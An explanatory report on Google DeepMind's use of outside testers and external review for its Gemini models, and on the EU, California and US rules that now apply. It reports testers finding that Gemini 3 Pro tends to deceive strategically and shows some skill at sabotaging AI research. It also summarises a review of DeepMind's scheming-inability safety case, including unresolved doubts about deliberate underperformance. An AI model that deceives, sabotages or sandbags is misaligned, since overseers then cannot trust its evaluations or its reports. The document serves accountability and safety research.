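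*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* gives the most specific comment on version 3.1. The review, written in a personal capacity, is a close reading of the text and gives no scores. It calls the update a "meaningful improvement" but judges external accountability "still limited", and suggests that Google specify when it would seek outside input. Anthropic's newer policy does this by committing the company, under certain conditions, to seek external review of its Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. Google could adopt a similar rule and still choose the reviewers itself.

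## Has Google DeepMind involved outsiders in practice, and must it now?

Google DeepMind has involved outsiders, mainly as testers. It was already doing so in May 2024, when it wrote that it would explore the idea. Outside groups began testing its models in 2023, with Gemini 1.0. They had some weeks to test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and could turn its safety filters down or off. Google has since published more of what its testers find, but it makes the release decisions itself. Rules in the EU and California now cover some of what the framework leaves optional.

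### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published no model card. A spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release, but did not answer when asked whether the UK or US government's AI institute had evaluated it, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The silence was noticeable because Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

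Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model's release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until all its users had the model.

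Another critic, Thomas Woodside, noted that Google had last reported on dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February, according to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025). That weakens Shah and colleagues' 2024 defence, which cited the company's published test results as evidence that it was doing the work.

Google's first card did not mention external testing. On 28 April the company added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. The campaign group PauseAI concluded in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had explicitly broken its Seoul promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its models. The charge is stronger when judged by the promise's purpose than by its wording, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for individual models and doesn't oblige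 a company to answer journalists. Nolan and Kahn wrote only that Google was "potentially in violation".

More detail came out later in 2025, partly from Google's answers to a survey. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the testers could send queries to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off but could not look inside the model. The longest continuous access any tester had was between three and five weeks. Google paid the testers, let them choose their methods and did not log their queries. The testers then gave Google their analyses and raw data, and Google's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

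The institute lists the version it tested as "Preview 05-06", which seems to mean 6 May. If so, it tested the model before the final version came out but about six weeks after the public first got access. Some testing must have happened earlier, since the card mentioned it in April.

OpenAI was more open about GPT-5 that year. It named nine outside groups, including METR and the UK and US government institutes, and gave at least one of them a version without safety training. METR published its full report. But the longest access OpenAI gave was shorter than Google's, and it kept the final say over what appeared in its own safety document.

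### What outsiders found in Gemini 3

Google said much more about outside testing in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025. It still didn't name the testers, but it summarised their findings in each area of risk.

| Area | What the outside testers found | Google's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Saves time for trained users; little or even negative help for others | Consistent with internal tests |
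| Radiological and nuclear | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second of four grades | Consistent with internal tests |
| Cybersecurity | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks; weaker on hard ones | Consistent with internal tests |
| Harmful manipulation | Few overtly harmful answers to about 75,000 prompts | A useful complement to internal tests |
| Sabotage of AI research | More able than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable at complex sabotage | Agreed |
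| Deception | A substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances | Could affect users in rare cases; severe harm very unlikely |

Google wrote that these findings "informed the CCL determination", so outsiders had some influence on the most important judgement in the framework. It is hard to say how much, because the outsiders mostly agreed with Google's own staff. Google's experts accepted the least comfortable finding, which was on deception, but reasoned that Gemini 3 Pro was too poor at stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm by deceiving people.

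The testers also worked on a "similar earlier version", and Google judged that the final model was not materially more capable. The launch decision then went through the company's "internal decision making processes". Outsiders did have the power to approve one thing, the study of whether the model could manipulate people. Google DeepMind runs the research ethics committee that approved it, but the committee's members and chair are academics from outside the company.

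Google later named some of the testers. In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), from February, lists the same three and adds that the UK AI Security Institute, the renamed UK AI Safety Institute, had early access. Google doesn't match testers to findings in either account, so readers can't tell whom to ask about the result on deception.

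The two accounts also help show who decides. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The Responsibility and Safety Council was still at work in December 2025, although Google had dropped it from the framework in version 3.0. Google does not say that outside experts have a seat on either body.

### The thresholds that models have met

Google's models have met alert thresholds at least five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro each met one for cybersecurity. So did Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also met the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Google says none of the four models reached a critical capability level (CCL).

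Under version 1.0, each of these was an example of when Google might alert outside bodies, but none triggers the later disclosure clause. Google does not mention telling a government about any of them in its Gemini 3 Pro report. British officials may well have known about that model's hacking skills from their early access, but that access depended on an invitation to test the model.

The closest case was Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL, and concluded that it hadn't only after further analysis. Google's policy in such cases is to apply mitigations as a precaution. A government would presumably want to know about a model that might have reached a CCL, but it is unclear whether the clause would ever cover one.

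Google then changed how it assesses these risks. It describes the new version, 3.0, as better calibrated to real-world harm. Under version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the CBRN alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark. The new calibration may be right, since answering questions about cloning is very different from building a weapon. But Google reports no outside check on the change.

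Something similar happened in cybersecurity. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold by solving 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's existing test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL, partly because preliminary results showed that it couldn't complete any of 13 new simulated attacks from start to finish. A third party had helped to write both sets of challenges, but Google left the final judgement to cybersecurity experts whom its report does not name.

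### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages in October 2026. The first users were vetted cyber defenders, who got access without the usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, SecurityWeek). They had early access as trusted users, and this kind of access gives nobody the job of judging whether the model is safe to release.

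Google's safety reports now routinely include formal testing by outsiders, though Google DeepMind's policy still doesn't require any. Its report on Argon has a subsection on independent external testing under each of CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, and a separate section on working with other third parties.

### A safety case under outside review

The most thorough outside review of Google's safety work came from people the company had not hired. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., April 2026) examines the company's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. One author works at SaferAI, which had scored Google's framework the year before.

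According to the safety case, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do severe harm by scheming, because that would require both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, and tests show that the model lacks at least one of these. Google relied on similar reasoning when it played down the deception that outsiders found in Gemini 3 Pro.

Barrett and colleagues criticized both steps. On the first, they pointed out that ordinary people under ordinary oversight have caused enormous damage without any stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents, but a saboteur with the same access could presumably have done the same. Knight Capital is the weaker example because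 its loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, while the CrowdStrike crash easily exceeds it.

On the second step, the reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on Google's chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the more important claim that it lacks them in real use. Google also had no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not make clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

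The reviewers had very little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They never learned whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or regarded it as exploratory research. If it was only research, some of their criticisms are too harsh, since they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. They also had no access to any unpublished risk analysis, so some of the gaps they found may exist only in what the company published.

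Barrett and colleagues called the safety case unusually explicit for a public justification of a model's deployment, and said its weaknesses reflected the state of the field. They could review it only because Google had published it. But their paper appeared about a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, too late to influence the release.

### Assessors inside other companies

Two of Google's rivals have since given outsiders much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within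 an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI had already argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments protect against blind spots.

Neither company has given its assessors a vote on releases. But an assessor working inside a company can study its training runs, its internal use of models and its decisions, which outside testers normally can't.

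For Gemini 3, by contrast, Google described testing in which outside groups examined a version of the model and Google summarised the results. Some questions about Google's models are hard to settle with such testing. In its Argon report, the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may be compatible, but only someone with access to the company's internal records could check.

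### What Google must now do

The EU's rules go furthest in requiring outside involvement. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Google said in July 2025 that it would sign the code, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give those evaluators enough access, information, time and resources.

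The code lets a company skip outside evaluation if the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The first exception could cover many minor updates to Gemini. The second is harder to judge from outside, because a company that gives evaluators short notice or poor terms will have more trouble finding them.

Google's 2025 practice partly met the code's standards. The code bars companies from storing or analysing evaluators' queries without permission, and Google did not log them. But the code's examples of adequate access include a model's internal activations and chains of thought, while testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could only send queries. Those examples are not minimum requirements, and Google first released the model before the code existed.

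Signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and tell it about serious incidents. This duty is broader than anything in Google's disclosure clause, because a public authority now gets a report on a new Gemini model even if the model is far from reaching a CCL.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, by contrast requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That amount is trivial for a company of Google's size, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety policy might matter.

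How much the state can enforce depends on the wording. In version 3.0, Google wrote that it conducts a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and a prosecutor could check that against the dates. The aim to share information with governments is harder to enforce, because the state would have to show that Google never had the aim, or perhaps that it made no effort at all. The promise to involve outside experts "as needed" is no easier to enforce. The law may discourage firm promises, since writing "we will" creates a legal risk that writing "we aim to" avoids.

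SB 53 makes up for some of this with duties that don't depend on a company's wording. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, and when it releases a new frontier model it must report how far outside evaluators were involved. It could report that they weren't involved at all, if that were true. But it probably could not do what Google did in spring 2025, when Google released a model with no report and did not answer the question about government testers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

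The US federal arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

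Both interventions concerned Google's rivals, and Google's part is harder to establish. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so the public can't check what the government asks of Google or how it uses the access it gets.
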